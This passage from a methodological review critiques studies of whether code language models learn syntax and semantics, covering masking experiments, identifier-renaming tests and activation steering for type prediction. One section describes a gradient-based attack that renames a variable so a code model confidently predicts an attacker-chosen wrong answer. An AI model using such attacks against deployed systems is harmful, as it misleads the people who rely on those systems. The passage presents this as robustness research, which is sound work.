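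Program length also makes the effects hard to compare. If a model restored all five masked nodes under the random mask and none under the other, the effect would be −0.40 in the shortest program and −0.05 in the one with 200 nodes. A large effect for `for` statements may therefore mean that they make up a larger share of the snippets they appear in. Scoring only the masked positions would remove this problem.

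### Better-matched masks

A fairer control would hide the same number of consecutive tokens without lining up with a construct. In the function above, moving the gap one token to the left hides `0 for p in prices: s = s +` and leaves the final `p` visible. Both gaps contain ten tokens and have nine in common. Averaging over shifts to the left and right would help balance which tokens stay visible.

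Even then, a difference between the masks would only show whether complete constructs are easier or harder to restore than other gaps. To find out what the model learned from code, researchers could give the same masks to RoBERTa, which was trained on English, and to an untrained copy of CodeBERT. If training on code improved the restoration of constructs more than that of shifted gaps, that would be better evidence that the model had learned syntax. They should also record how often the completed program parses, because a valid `while` loop in place of a `for` loop is not a syntax error.

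### Nearly the same numbers in do_code

The masking experiment in do_code used CodeBERT and 8,299 Python methods. For ten of the eleven node types, its Jaccard effects match SyntaxEval's to within 0.001, including −0.101 for `for` statements and −0.075 for identifiers. The model is the same and the data appear to come from the same collection, so this is probably the same experiment reported again and adds little independent evidence.

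But do_code also reports correlations, and one of them casts doubt on the estimate for identifiers. The correlation between the type of mask and the Jaccard score is only 0.0024. If the two groups are the same size, the difference between their mean scores is this correlation times the standard deviation of the scores, divided by 0.5. Scores between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so the unadjusted difference can't exceed 0.0024. The adjusted estimate is −0.075, even though both groups should contain the same snippets, leaving nothing to adjust for. The matching procedure may have created this effect, unless the two figures come from different data.

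Palacio and colleagues also interpret these results differently from their earlier ones. When they varied the number of layers, they took a high correlation and a small effect as evidence of confounding. But with `for` clauses, they take a correlation of −0.42 and an effect of −0.053 as evidence that there is no confounding. The gap between the correlation and the effect isn't enough to determine whether there is confounding in either case.

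### The best-predicted tokens are the most common

Another part of do_code groups Java tokens into categories and compares the probabilities that three left-to-right models give to the correct token in each category. The best-predicted category was "blocks", which includes brackets and semicolons and was also the most frequent category in all four Java test sets. Palacio and colleagues suggest that the models understand syntax better than semantics, but acknowledge that the prevalence of each category in the training data partly explains the differences.

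Frequency doesn't explain the whole ranking, because test-related tokens were the rarest category but still among the better predicted. This exception is weak, since their median score for GPT-2 was only 0.01, against 0.09 for blocks. Both values seem very low for models that, according to the same paper, rarely made syntactic errors. The paper doesn't fully explain how it "normalised" the scores, so they are hard to interpret as probabilities.

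Brackets and similar tokens make up a large share of most programs. Rahman (2018), in *Analyzing the Predictability of Source Code*, found that separators such as brackets and semicolons account for 44% of Java tokens and 42% of Python tokens. With keywords and operators included, the shares are 59% and 53%. When he removed all these tokens, the average number of bits needed to predict a Java token from the two before it rose by 90%. Rahman, Palani and Rigby (2019), in *Natural Software Revisited*, conclude that without them, code is only slightly more predictable than English.

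This matters for SyntaxEval too, because random masks often hide separators, which are usually easy to restore. do_code counts success on brackets as evidence that models have learned syntax when it compares token categories, but in its masking experiment the same success raises the random control's score and so counts as evidence against syntax learning.

Whether frequency is a confounder depends on the claim. If the claim is that a model predicts a token well because the token is a bracket, frequency is a mediator, because the grammar makes brackets common. But if the claim is that the model predicts brackets well because it has learned the rule for them, frequency is a confounder. It gives the model more examples of the rule to learn from, and it also makes brackets a good guess for a model that hasn't learned the rule.

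### Matching frequency and adding an n-gram baseline

One remedy is to compare tokens that are about equally common in the training data. Another is to subtract what a simple n-gram model can do. A trigram model looks at the previous two tokens and predicts whatever followed them most often in training. Here is an invented example with both:

| Tokens | Occurrences in training | Code model right | Trigram model right |
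|---|---|---|---|
| `)` | 1,000,000 | 94% | 88% |
| `=` | 900,000 | 90% | 70% |
| Other operators | 600,000 | 45% | 20% |

Weighted by these counts, the code model's accuracy on operators is 72%, which makes closing brackets appear 22 points easier. But `=` is almost as common as `)`, and the gap between those two is only 4 points, so most of the 22-point gap came from comparing a common token with rare ones.

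If the code model is right wherever the trigram model is, it corrects half of the trigram model's errors on `)` (6 of 12 points) and two thirds of its errors on `=` (20 of 30). This suggests that the code model learned more about where to put `=` than about where to put `)`, even though it is more accurate on `)`.

An even closer match compares the same token in different places. Consider these two lines:

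```python
n = len(items)
print(len(items))
```

After `items)`, the first line ends and the second needs another closing bracket. A trigram model uses only `items` and `)` to predict what comes next, so it makes the same prediction for both lines and gets one wrong. To get both right, a model has to use something from earlier in the line. That could be a count of open brackets or a memorised phrase such as `print(len(`, so a good test would use unfamiliar function names and deeper nesting.

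*Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* (2025) uses a similar task to study CodeLlama-7b. The model must complete an unfinished line such as `print(str(1` with a single token that has the right number of closing brackets, here `))`. This test still needs a frequency baseline, because `)` and `))` are separate tokens and may not be equally common. If one, two and three brackets are each correct in a third of the prompts, a model that always picks the most common of the three tokens scores 33%.

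### ASTxplainer and words shared with English

Palacio, Velasco and colleagues (2023) used ASTxplainer to examine left-to-right models without masking. In *Evaluating and Explaining Large Language Models for Code Using Syntactic Structures*, they recorded the probability that each of twelve models assigned to every correct token in recent Python code. They then took the median probability of the tokens in each syntax-tree node and grouped the nodes into categories.

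Using the median instead of the mean can change a node's score. In the paper's example, a parameter list has five tokens with probabilities of 0.07, 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. The paper gives the node a score of 0.23, which is the mean, but the median is 0.1.

The most informative comparison follows a CodeGen model with 2 billion parameters through three stages of training:

| Training so far | Loops | Scope | Types | All categories |
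|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly English | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Plus several programming languages | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Plus more Python | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

"Scope" includes brackets. The last row alone doesn't show how much the model learned from the extra training on code. Loops and types have similar scores there, but loops scored just as highly before that training, while types gained 33 points. The researchers suggest that `for` and `while` are easy for models trained mostly on English because the words have similar meanings in English. They also point out that type names are rare in Python, so some of the gain for types could come from seeing those names more often.

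In a causal analysis that adjusts for length and complexity, ASTxplainer also estimates that higher confidence in identifiers lowers a model's overall prediction loss, with effects of −1.78 for the weakest model and −2.89 for the strongest. This relationship is largely true by definition, because the loss is calculated from the same probabilities. In a method with ten tokens, four of them identifiers, doubling the probability of each identifier lowers the average loss by 0.4 bits, while doubling the probability of a single `lambda` lowers it by only 0.1. Common categories therefore tend to have larger "effects" in any model, whether or not it has learned their syntax.

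### Knowing the tree without predicting the token

*Bringing Structure to Naturalness* (Pârtachi and Sugiyama, 2025) gives a reason to doubt SyntaxEval's assumption that a model that has learned syntax well will restore masked code well. Pârtachi and Sugiyama trained small neural networks that take the syntax tree as input, then hid one random token per program, along with any part of the tree that would reveal it. The networks predicted the hidden token about as well as n-gram models for Ruby, and worse for Python and Java.

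These networks were small and the researchers didn't tune them, so larger ones might do better. But their input included almost the whole tree, so many of their errors must have occurred because the input didn't show which name or value the programmer chose. A model can fail to restore a token for the same reason, even if its hidden states represent the tree perfectly.

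## Renaming identifiers while behaviour stays fixed

Consistent renaming keeps a program's behaviour fixed and removes the programmer's intention as a confounder, because the researcher picks the new names. A change in the model's scores is harder to interpret, since new names can remove useful information, supply false information, or just look odd.

### Which names can change

Renaming `area` is safe because the function defines the variable and contains every use of it. Renaming a call to `len` would break the program, because Python defines `len` elsewhere. Some programs also look names up as text. For example, `getattr(order, "total")` fetches the attribute `total`, so renaming the attribute without also changing the string changes what the program does.

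Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) developed Face/Off, a renaming method that changes only names defined in the snippet and leaves out cases where a name could affect a lookup. They then check that the syntax tree is otherwise identical. Another way to check that behaviour stays fixed is to run a project's tests, though this can miss changes that no test covers. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) applied 14 kinds of edit, one at a time, to three Python projects with 42,971 tests in total, and every test kept its outcome.

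Face/Off compares several ways of naming the same code. These are the first two lines of the five-line program without type annotations, with invented replacements:

| Names | Code |
|---|---|
| Original | `def capped_area(width, height): area = width * height` |
| Similar | `def limited_area(breadth, height): size = breadth * height` |
| Anonymous | `def func0(para0, para1): var0 = para0 * para1` |
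| Misleading | `def merge_users(old, new): merged = old * new` |
| Shuffled | `def height(area, capped_area): width = area * capped_area` |

Shen and colleagues take the misleading names from another snippet, called the donor, chosen at random. They don't check how different the donor's purpose is, so a few of its names may fit by chance.

### Names chosen by an attacker

Early renaming studies searched for the name that would most mislead the model. Yefet, Alon and Yahav (*Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, 2019) used a model's gradients to find the replacement name that should most increase the probability of a chosen wrong answer, tried it, and repeated the search if necessary. One of their targets was code2vec, which predicts a Java method's name from its body. It correctly predicted `sort` for a sorting method with 98.54% probability. After they renamed one variable from `array`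 to `ttypes`, it predicted `contains` with 99.97% probability.

Across three kinds of model, the attack produced the attacker's chosen wrong answer up to 89% of the time and a wrong answer of any kind up to 94% of the time. Some defences made the attack much less successful while reducing the model's accuracy by only 2%.

These are worst-case results, because the attacker can search a large vocabulary for a name that works. The name `ttypes` has no obvious connection with `contains`, so the model was probably reacting to a quirk of the string rather than to its meaning. Face/Off's random donors give a better idea of how models respond to ordinary bad names.

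### Falling scores on four tasks

Shen and colleagues tested models on four tasks. In matching, a model decides whether a description fits a snippet. In search, it ranks snippets for a query, and the score is the average of 100 divided by the correct snippet's rank. In summarization, it describes a snippet, and the score is ROUGE-L, which measures how much the wording overlaps with a human description. In completion, it finishes a function, and the score is the percentage of functions that pass hidden tests.

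| Task and model | Original | Similar | Anonymous | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Matching** | | | | |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 78.3 | 71.5 | 67.6 | 57.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.0 | 91.8 | 87.6 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.5 | 86.6 | 85.3 | 73.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.3 | 84.7 | 79.7 | 67.9 |
| **Search** | | | | |
| CodeBERT | 93.1 | 84.2 | 72.8 | 37.1 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 94.0 | 86.8 | 79.8 | 45.8 |
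| Text-embedding-3 | 91.5 | 78.1 | 72.2 | 47.2 |
| **Summaries** | | | | |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 18.8 | 14.1 | 15.0 | 12.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 17.8 | 15.5 | 15.3 | 13.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 19.9 | 17.3 | 15.9 | 14.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.8 | 15.3 | 14.4 | 13.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 22.2 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 12.3 |
| CodeBERT | 19.5 | 13.2 | 13.8 | 9.8 |
| CodeT5 | 22.6 | 17.0 | 16.8 | 11.7 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 20.1 | 15.9 | 13.0 | 9.7 |
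| **Completion** | | | | |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.9 | 61.4 | 65.4 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.2 | 52.3 | 58.3 | 40.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2 | 83.1 | 89.4 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.2 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 73.2 |

(For GPT-3.5's matching score with anonymous names, two other tables in the paper give about 71.5, the same as the score for similar names here. The paper may have mixed up the two.)

Misleading names gave the lowest score in every row. In the matching task, half of the descriptions are wrong, and most models almost never accepted those. Scores fell mainly because models rejected correct descriptions. GPT-3.5 accepted 56.5% of the correct descriptions with original names but only 15.0% with misleading names. A model that rejected every description would score 50%, so 57.2% is only slightly better.

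### When names are fair evidence

A model that scores lower in these tasks may still know something of semantics. Names are good evidence of what code is for, especially when a snippet calls functions defined elsewhere. They also help models write code. In *What Makes In-Context Examples Effective for Code Generation?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that removing descriptive names from the examples in a prompt lowered success by up to 30 percentage points.

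ROUGE-L also depends on word choice. A function and its description often share vocabulary, so an accurate summary of anonymised code can lose points for using different words. Shen and colleagues tested how much structure matters by randomly shuffling all the tokens in each snippet. GPT-3.5 scored 15.04 on the shuffled snippets and 14.97 on intact snippets with anonymous names. The summary scores are therefore poor evidence about whether a model follows a program's logic.

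For the completion task, Shen and colleagues withheld the problem description, so the function's name was an important clue to its purpose. One function begins by calculating a mean and should return the mean absolute deviation. When they renamed it `even_odd_count`, GPT-3.5 wrote code that counted even and odd numbers. A programmer given the same fragment might well be misled too. But anonymous names lowered GPT-3.5's score by only 1.6 points, so it could usually finish functions without helpful names. It may also have memorised some of the solutions, because the problems come from HumanEval, a widely copied benchmark.

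### Outputs that follow the donor

In their most convincing experiment, Shen and colleagues gave the models two descriptions to choose from, one of the actual code and one of the donor. These are the percentages of correct choices:

| Model | Original | Anonymous | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.84 | 81.35 | 52.39 |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.63 | 98.63 | 73.27 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 98.98 | 98.63 | 78.66 |
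| GPT-4o-mini | 98.98 | 98.98 | 76.11 |

Anonymous names made almost no difference to three of the four models, so the rest of the code was enough for them to choose correctly. With misleading names, the same three models chose the donor's description 21 to 27% of the time. The loss of the original names can't explain this, since the anonymous snippets lack them too. Unfamiliar strings are also an unlikely cause, because the donor's names come from real code. Summaries also moved towards the donor's meaning but stayed closer to the original code's.

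The correct choices don't prove that the models followed the data flow, because Face/Off leaves literals and the names of outside functions in place. In a further test, Shen and colleagues moved each outside name into a single assignment at the top of the snippet. This lowered matching accuracy by 2.3 to 3.8 points compared with anonymised snippets that contained similar but useless code. They needed this control because useless code alone lowered GPT-3.5's score on the original programs by 14 points.

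### Prompts and retraining

Shen and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of bad names on summaries. They either gave the large models renamed examples with correct answers, or told the models that names might have changed and asked them to anonymise the code first. Several scores with misleading names improved, but none reached the original score.

They also fine-tuned three smaller models on ordinary code, on anonymised code, or on an equal mix. The scores in each cell are for original, anonymous and misleading names:

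| Model | Trained on ordinary code | Trained on anonymised code | Trained on a mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 19.50 / 13.75 / 9.84 | 18.49 / 15.83 / 13.83 | 19.31 / 15.91 / 10.37 |
| CodeT5 | 22.64 / 16.75 / 11.69 | 20.85 / 19.24 / 14.95 | 22.68 / 19.28 / 12.34 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 22.22 / 13.63 / 12.31 | 20.73 / 17.87 / 15.95 | 21.34 / 17.81 / 13.17 |

Training on anonymised code recovered between a third and a half of the performance lost to anonymous names. That part of the loss probably came from too little training on such code. Shen and colleagues take the remaining gap as a sign that the problem is entrenched, but some gap is inevitable if names contain information that the rest of the snippet doesn't.

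### Types that the code settles

Shen and colleagues also ran a control in which the model shouldn't need a variable's name to infer its type. They chose 317 Python variables whose types follow from nearby code, such as a literal or a comparison, and removed annotations and comments. They then changed only the target variable's name and asked the model for its type. The misleading names came from variables of a different type.

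| Name of the target variable | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5% | 82.6% | 90.2% |
| Anonymous | 88.3% | 79.5% | 90.2% |
| Misleading | 89.0% | 84.9% | 87.4% |

Accuracy changed by −3.2 to +2.2 points compared with the original names, and none of these changes was statistically significant. But GPT-4o-mini did significantly better with misleading names than with anonymous ones.

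This fits the large losses in the other tasks. In `x = [3, 5]`, the brackets already determine the type, so the name `x` adds nothing. A function's purpose is much less certain from its code alone, so a model that uses all the evidence should rely more on the name.

But the control also changed much less of the program. The main experiments replaced every eligible name, including the function's. When Shen and colleagues replaced a single name before asking for a summary, the average score was 16.78 for function names, 18.49 for parameters and 19.03 for local variables. *How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?* (2023) also found that function definition names matter a lot in code search. The small change may therefore partly explain the small effect on types, especially since contradictory names throughout a program did make types harder to decode in *TypeProbe*. Renaming every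 variable in the type control would show how much the size of the change matters.

### Code search in C and C++

*CLARC* provides 1,245 pairs of queries and functions for testing code search. A language model wrote the queries, with instructions not to mention names from the code. Neutral names keep a hint of their role, as in `func_a` or `var_b`, while random names don't. These are the search scores for original, neutral and random names, on the same scale as before:

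| Model | Standard library only | Custom types | Helper functions included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyage-code-3 | 87 / 84 / 81 | 92 / 77 / 69 | 85 / 59 / 61 |
| Nomic-emb-code | 86 / 84 / 73 | 92 / 68 / 48 | 65 / 34 / 26 |
| OASIS | 87 / 84 / 79 | 88 / 69 / 60 | 64 / 36 / 31 |
| OpenAI embedding | 80 / 70 / 61 | 82 / 37 / 28 | 79 / 29 / 29 |
| CodeT5+ | 59 / 40 / 30 | 47 / 16 / 11 | 18 / 5 / 5 |

The paper concludes that the models rely heavily on names instead of semantics. But the best three models lost only 2 to 3 points when names were replaced with neutral ones in functions that used nothing beyond the standard library. They lost far more with custom types, whose names may be the only clue to what they represent. The large losses with helper functions are better evidence of a weakness, because those snippets include the helpers' code.

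Neither neutral nor random names describe what the code does, so the loss of descriptive names can't explain the gap between them, which was 3.5 to 11 points in the first group. Neutral names hint at whether they belong to a function, which may explain a little of the gap, but syntax usually shows this anyway. The rare strings and awkward tokens in random names are a more likely cause.

*CLARC* also reports that fine-tuning leaves the gaps in place, but its own results only partly support this. In the first group, training on neutral names shrank CodeT5+'s gap from nearly 19 points to about 2, with scores of 74.49 on original names and 72.69 on neutral ones. With custom types, a gap of 22 points remained. We would expect this pattern if training can get a model used to odd names but can't restore lost information.

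### Controls for each explanation

Different comparisons can separate the possible causes of a lower score:

| Possible cause | Comparison |
|---|---|
| The task needs information from the names | Use a task that the code fully settles, such as predicting a program's output |
| The new names mislead the model | Compare misleading with neutral names, and see whether errors follow the names' meaning |
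| The new names are rare or split into more tokens | Shuffle the program's own names, which keeps the same strings |
| The model remembers the original program | Use programs written after the model's training |

Shen and colleagues tested shuffled names only on summarization, where keeping the same words raises the score by itself. Shuffling would be more informative in output prediction. Other researchers try to avoid rare strings by choosing natural replacement names, as *HEJ-Robust* (2026) does for program repair.

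*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) tested how well models predict the output of 20 short functions. The best model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, got 63.8% right with original names, 64.2% with neutral names and 51.8% with misleading names. SmolLM3-3B scored 45.0%, 44.0% and 34.2%. Rarity can't easily explain the drop with misleading names, because those were meaningful words, while the neutral names were short or incoherent. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) reports something similar for the formal rules of games, where conflicting dictionary words did the most harm and random strings the least.

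But Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, found almost the reverse. These are the percentages of correct predictions on 96 solutions to competition problems:

| Model | Original | Placeholders | Lookalike strings | Medical terms | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
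| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Renaming identifiers to lookalike strings, made of characters such as `l` and `1`, hurt performance the most in all four models. These strings make variables hard to tell apart, which is a problem for people too and is unrelated to what the names mean.

*When Names Disappear* suggests that familiar names help models recall memorised outputs. To test this, the researchers changed the inputs and counted how often a model still gave the old output. GPT-4o did so 13 times with the original names and twice with misleading ones. Yet misleading names lowered its accuracy on the original inputs by only 0.6 points, so recall probably added little to its score.

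These studies differ in their models, programs and replacement names, and none of the explanations fits all the results. Unusual edits might also make a model stop following the task instructions, which would lower scores whatever the new names were.

### Newer models and familiar repositories

All of Face/Off's models date from 2024 or earlier. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models as agents that fix bugs in whole Python repositories. They renamed each repository's files, classes and functions, so that `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`, and translated the bug reports and the agents' commands to match. GPT-5.1's success rate fell from 44.6% to 37.2%, GPT-5.4-mini's from 46.8% to 40.4%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's from 72.8% to 66.8%. The agents also took 33% to 112% more steps.

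Memory is a strong rival explanation here. From partial bug reports, each model could recall details such as the affected files or the fix for more than 65% of the tasks. Renaming combined with three other changes cut GPT-5.4-mini's success on these tasks from 46.8% to 35.6%. As a control, Chen and colleagues tested the model on 110 tasks created after its release, and it solved 17.27% of them with or without the changes.

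This is the right control for familiarity, but it is small. The model solved only about 19 of the new tasks, so the same proportional loss would have been four or five tasks.

Other results for recent agents are mixed. Mahmud and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 and three other models with random combinations of their 14 edits, one of which is renaming. Average losses were at most 6.7 points and statistically significant in 6 of 16 settings, but because the edits were combined, the study can't isolate the effect of renaming. On security puzzles, *Capture the Flags* (2026) found models "highly robust to disrupted names". A bad name in the output doesn't always mean that the model misunderstood the code. In a small case study, *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 usually kept wrong names when it rebuilt obfuscated code, even beside comments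 that correctly described the operation. The effects may differ for the stronger models released since these studies.

### Scores that survive renaming

A stable score doesn't prove that a model follows data flow. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, Asjad (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 to suggest names for C code that had been reconstructed from machine code and had only generic names such as `iVar1`. The main test used 20 functions that Asjad wrote too late for the model to have memorised them. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match with the real names, the model's suggestions scored 0.072 above chance.

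Asjad then compared two ways of changing the generic names. Consistent renaming preserved every link between occurrences of the same variable. Scrambling gave each occurrence its own random name and preserved only 28% of the links, about as many as expected by chance. Neither change had a detectable effect on the quality of the suggested names. For scrambling, the difference was +0.001 (95% confidence interval −0.026 to +0.026).

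The model may have relied on the operators, constants and loops, which both changes leave intact. If Asjad had tested only consistent renaming, the stable score could have been mistaken for evidence that the model was following the data flow.

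## Steering type predictions after misleading edits

When a model gives wrong answers after renaming, it may never have learned to analyse code, or it may have learned but fail on unusual text. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations. In *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, Lucchetti and Guha (2025) tried to do so by adding a fixed vector to the hidden states of models that had begun to mispredict types. This restored many of the correct predictions. They conclude that models learn a robust mechanism for predicting types, but that it fails to activate when edits are misleading. Their results are good evidence that the models could still predict the right types, but weaker evidence that the models did so from the program's semantics.

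### Edits that continue until the model fails

Python and TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, let programmers annotate some variables and leave others without a type. Lucchetti and Guha took real files that pass a type checker, removed one annotation at a time, and kept the cases where the model filled the gap correctly. Here is a case modelled on one of their illustrations, with `?` for the gap and `float` as the right answer:

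```python
class Order:
    def __init__(self, total):
        self.total = total

def add_fee(order: Order, fee: ?):
    order.total = order.total + fee
```

They then applied random edits that don't change what the program does. An edit could rename a function's argument (`fee` to `tmp`), rename a type (`Order` to `Type0`), give a built-in type a second name, or delete another annotation (`: Order`). They checked the model's answer after each edit and stopped at the first wrong answer.

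Each original program p⁺ and its edited version p⁻ form a pair. If A(p) is the hidden state at layer ℓ for the last token before the missing type, and D is the set of pairs, the steering vector for that layer is the average difference:

v = (1/|D|) Σ (A(p⁺) − A(p⁻))

Lucchetti and Guha calculated v from hundreds of pairs. They then added it, usually at five neighbouring layers, to the hidden states of other edited programs that the model got wrong.

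### Recovery after each kind of edit

The first version of the study, posted in 2024, gives exact figures for StarCoderBase-1B, a code model with 1 billion parameters. These are the percentages of wrong predictions that each vector corrected:

| Edits | Python: own vector | Python: TypeScript vector | Python: random vector | TypeScript: own vector | TypeScript: Python vector | TypeScript: random vector |
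|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename types | 90 | 85 | 10 | 75 | 77 | 11 |
| Remove annotations | 48 | 38 | 20 | 41 | 36 | 31 |
| Rename variables | 24 | 24 | 17 | 29 | 20 | 26 |
| Rename types and variables | 56 | 38 | 13 | 49 | 55 | 9 |
| Rename types, remove annotations | 60 | 60 | 11 | 63 | 64 | 11 |
| Rename variables, remove annotations | 39 | 26 | 18 | 30 | 36 | 22 |
| All edits | 36 | 27 | 16 | 51 | 34 | 11 |

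The 7-billion-parameter version showed a similar pattern. Its own steering vectors corrected 84% of Python failures and 69% of TypeScript failures after types were renamed, but only 20% and 26% after variables were renamed. Random vectors corrected 11% and 9% of the variable-renaming failures, so steering had a clearer advantage over random vectors on these failures than it did in the smaller model.

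The published version covers five models of up to 7 billion parameters, including a general-purpose Llama model. In TypeScript, steering corrected 50 to 60% of failures after a mixture of edits and up to 80% after types were renamed.

Steering worked best in the later middle layers, and Lucchetti and Guha suggest that the type-prediction mechanism lies there. But the best layer for adding a vector may not be the layer that determines the type, because the change also affects every later layer. In the 2024 results, steering several layers worked much better than steering one when annotations had been removed, but about equally well when types had been renamed.

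### One vector, many types

Lucchetti and Guha's argument depends on using the same vector for every program. The vector can't contain the answer to each one, so the model must get the right type from the edited program. If a small change to its activations is enough for the model to do that, it probably had the ability already, and the edits only stopped it from recognising the task.

The vector might still have favoured a few common types, such as strings. To reduce this risk, the 2024 version limited each type to 25 examples, and steering worked no better on frequent types than on rare ones. The published test sets have 100 programs each, with at most four for any type. A vector that made the model always answer `str` could therefore correct at most 4% of them. Correcting 80% requires the right answer for at least 20 different types, which rules out a simple preference for common types.

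It is less clear that the models had stopped doing the task. The wrong answers that Lucchetti and Guha describe include `any`, `dict` and a made-up type called `Repository`. All of these are types or look like types, so it is more plausible that the models were still predicting types but had stopped using some of the evidence.

### Which evidence came back

That evidence may have been variable names. Lucchetti and Guha first raise the concern that a model might predict `int` for any variable called `n`, regardless of how the program uses it. Renaming types doesn't remove this cue. If a model first predicted `float` because of the name `fee`, and `Type0` then disrupted that prediction, steering could restore it while the model still relied on the name.

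The table fits this explanation closely. Recovery is highest when only types are renamed and variables keep their names. Renaming only variables is the most direct test of whether a model can predict types without relying on names, and there StarCoderBase-1B's vectors beat random ones by just 7 points in Python and 3 in TypeScript. The Python vector had less effect on the TypeScript failures than a random vector did.

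Low recovery doesn't prove that the model lacks a semantic mechanism either, because some of these programs don't determine the type. In `add_fee`, the code doesn't specify the type of `total`, so a type checker would accept `int` or even `str` for `fee`. The name is the best evidence that `fee` is an amount of money. Lucchetti and Guha write that their edits keep all the information needed to predict the type, but their own illustration also leaves the type undetermined. A better test would use variables whose types follow from nearby code, as the type control in Face/Off did, and rename all of them before steering.

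### Selecting programs for failure

In every test program, the model predicted the correct type before the edits and a wrong one afterwards. Accuracy without steering is therefore zero, and no change to the hidden states can lower it.

Stopping at the first wrong answer also selects for failures by a small margin. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of `float` from 0.45 to 0.40 and raises that of `int` from 0.38 to 0.41. The program now counts as a failure, although a small change could reverse the prediction. Repeated edits also increase the chance of a failure unrelated to types. If each edit had a 5% chance of causing one, about 23% of programs would fail within five edits.

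This concern is real, because random vectors corrected 9 to 31% of StarCoderBase-1B's failures without any information about types. In the 2024 version, Lucchetti and Guha attribute this to backup circuits, parts of a model that take over when something disturbs the usual ones. Narrow failures are a simpler explanation. Either way, the advantage over a random vector is a better measure than recovery alone. For renamed types, that advantage is 80 points in Python and 64 in TypeScript. If the random vectors were about as long as the steering vectors, narrow failures can't explain a gap that large.

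Testing only failures also hides any harm that steering does. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 edited programs right. A vector that corrects 50 of the 100 failures but spoils 90 of the 900 successes would lower accuracy from 90% to 86%, yet recovery measured on the failures alone would be 50%. When renaming everything in Haskell functions, He and colleagues avoided selecting only failures. They divided accuracy on all the renamed programs by accuracy on all the originals, and the best model, o3, kept 64.29% of its original accuracy. Steering studies could report accuracy on all edited programs with and without the vector.

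### Edited text and remembered files

The vector contains everything that differs on average between the original and edited programs. Part of that may be the difference between right and wrong predictions, but part is the difference between ordinary code and code with names like `__tmp0`. Adding the vector could therefore make the hidden states look more like those of unedited code. A random vector can't control for this because it is unrelated to the edits.

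A better control would use edited programs for which the model still predicts the correct type. The average difference in activations between these programs and their unedited versions captures the effect of editing without the effect of failing. If that vector corrected as many failures as the original steering vector, steering would mostly be removing signs that the program was edited.

Memorisation could also explain the result, since most of the models were trained on the original files. If strange names keep a model from matching an edited file to the original, steering it towards ordinary text could help it reproduce the original's annotation. Repeating the experiment with files written after the model's training would test this.

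Transfer between languages doesn't rule out either explanation. Lucchetti and Guha take the success of TypeScript vectors on Python, and the reverse, as evidence that the model represents types similarly in both languages. But they applied the same kinds of edit in both, so a vector that points from edited code to ordinary code could also transfer, whether or not the model represents types similarly. Joshi and colleagues call explanations that the available experiments can't distinguish an equivalence class. Testing a vector built from renamed types on programs with deleted annotations would distinguish them better than changing the language, because those two edits have less in common.

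### Fine-tuning and worked examples

In the 2024 version, Lucchetti and Guha also fine-tuned StarCoderBase-1B on Python programs with renamed types. The fine-tuned model matched the steered model on held-out programs within one pass through the training data, but it became much worse at writing code for HumanEval. By contrast, users can switch off a steering vector when they don't need it.

This comparison tells us more about which method is practical than about what the model had learned. Fine-tuning may have worked so quickly because the mechanism already existed, but it may also have taught the model a new rule for odd names. The fairest comparison of side effects would test code completion with the steering vector switched on. *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (2026) used similar vectors to change which programming language or library a model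 chose, and found that stronger steering can degrade the output.

The published version replaces fine-tuning with a prompt containing two solved examples of edited programs. These examples had a negligible effect on problems that steering could solve. Lucchetti and Guha infer that the mechanism is hard to activate by prompting. However, if the edits had made the model lose track of the task, the examples should have helped, so the result also counts slightly against the lost-task explanation. It isn't strong evidence for either view, because the steering vector was computed from hundreds of pairs, while the prompt contained only two examples.

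### Wrong answers that pass the type checker

A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from the original annotation, even if the type checker accepted it, so some of the "failures" were not type errors. For instance, `any` always passes because it places no restriction on the value. Many other predictions that differed from the annotation were vague but acceptable, such as `dict` where the programmer had written `Config`.

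Lucchetti and Guha compared 70 combinations of model, language and edit. Steering corrected fewer predictions in combinations where more unsteered answers passed the type checker (r = −0.687). They conclude that steering helps the model predict a valid type but doesn't make a vague type more precise.

The kind of edit could confound this correlation. Deleting annotations leaves the type checker with fewer grounds for rejecting an answer and the model with less evidence for the exact type. The two rates could then move in opposite directions even if steering worked equally well on valid and invalid answers within each kind of edit. Comparing valid and invalid answers separately for each kind of edit would remove this confounder.

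### Hidden states that no program produces

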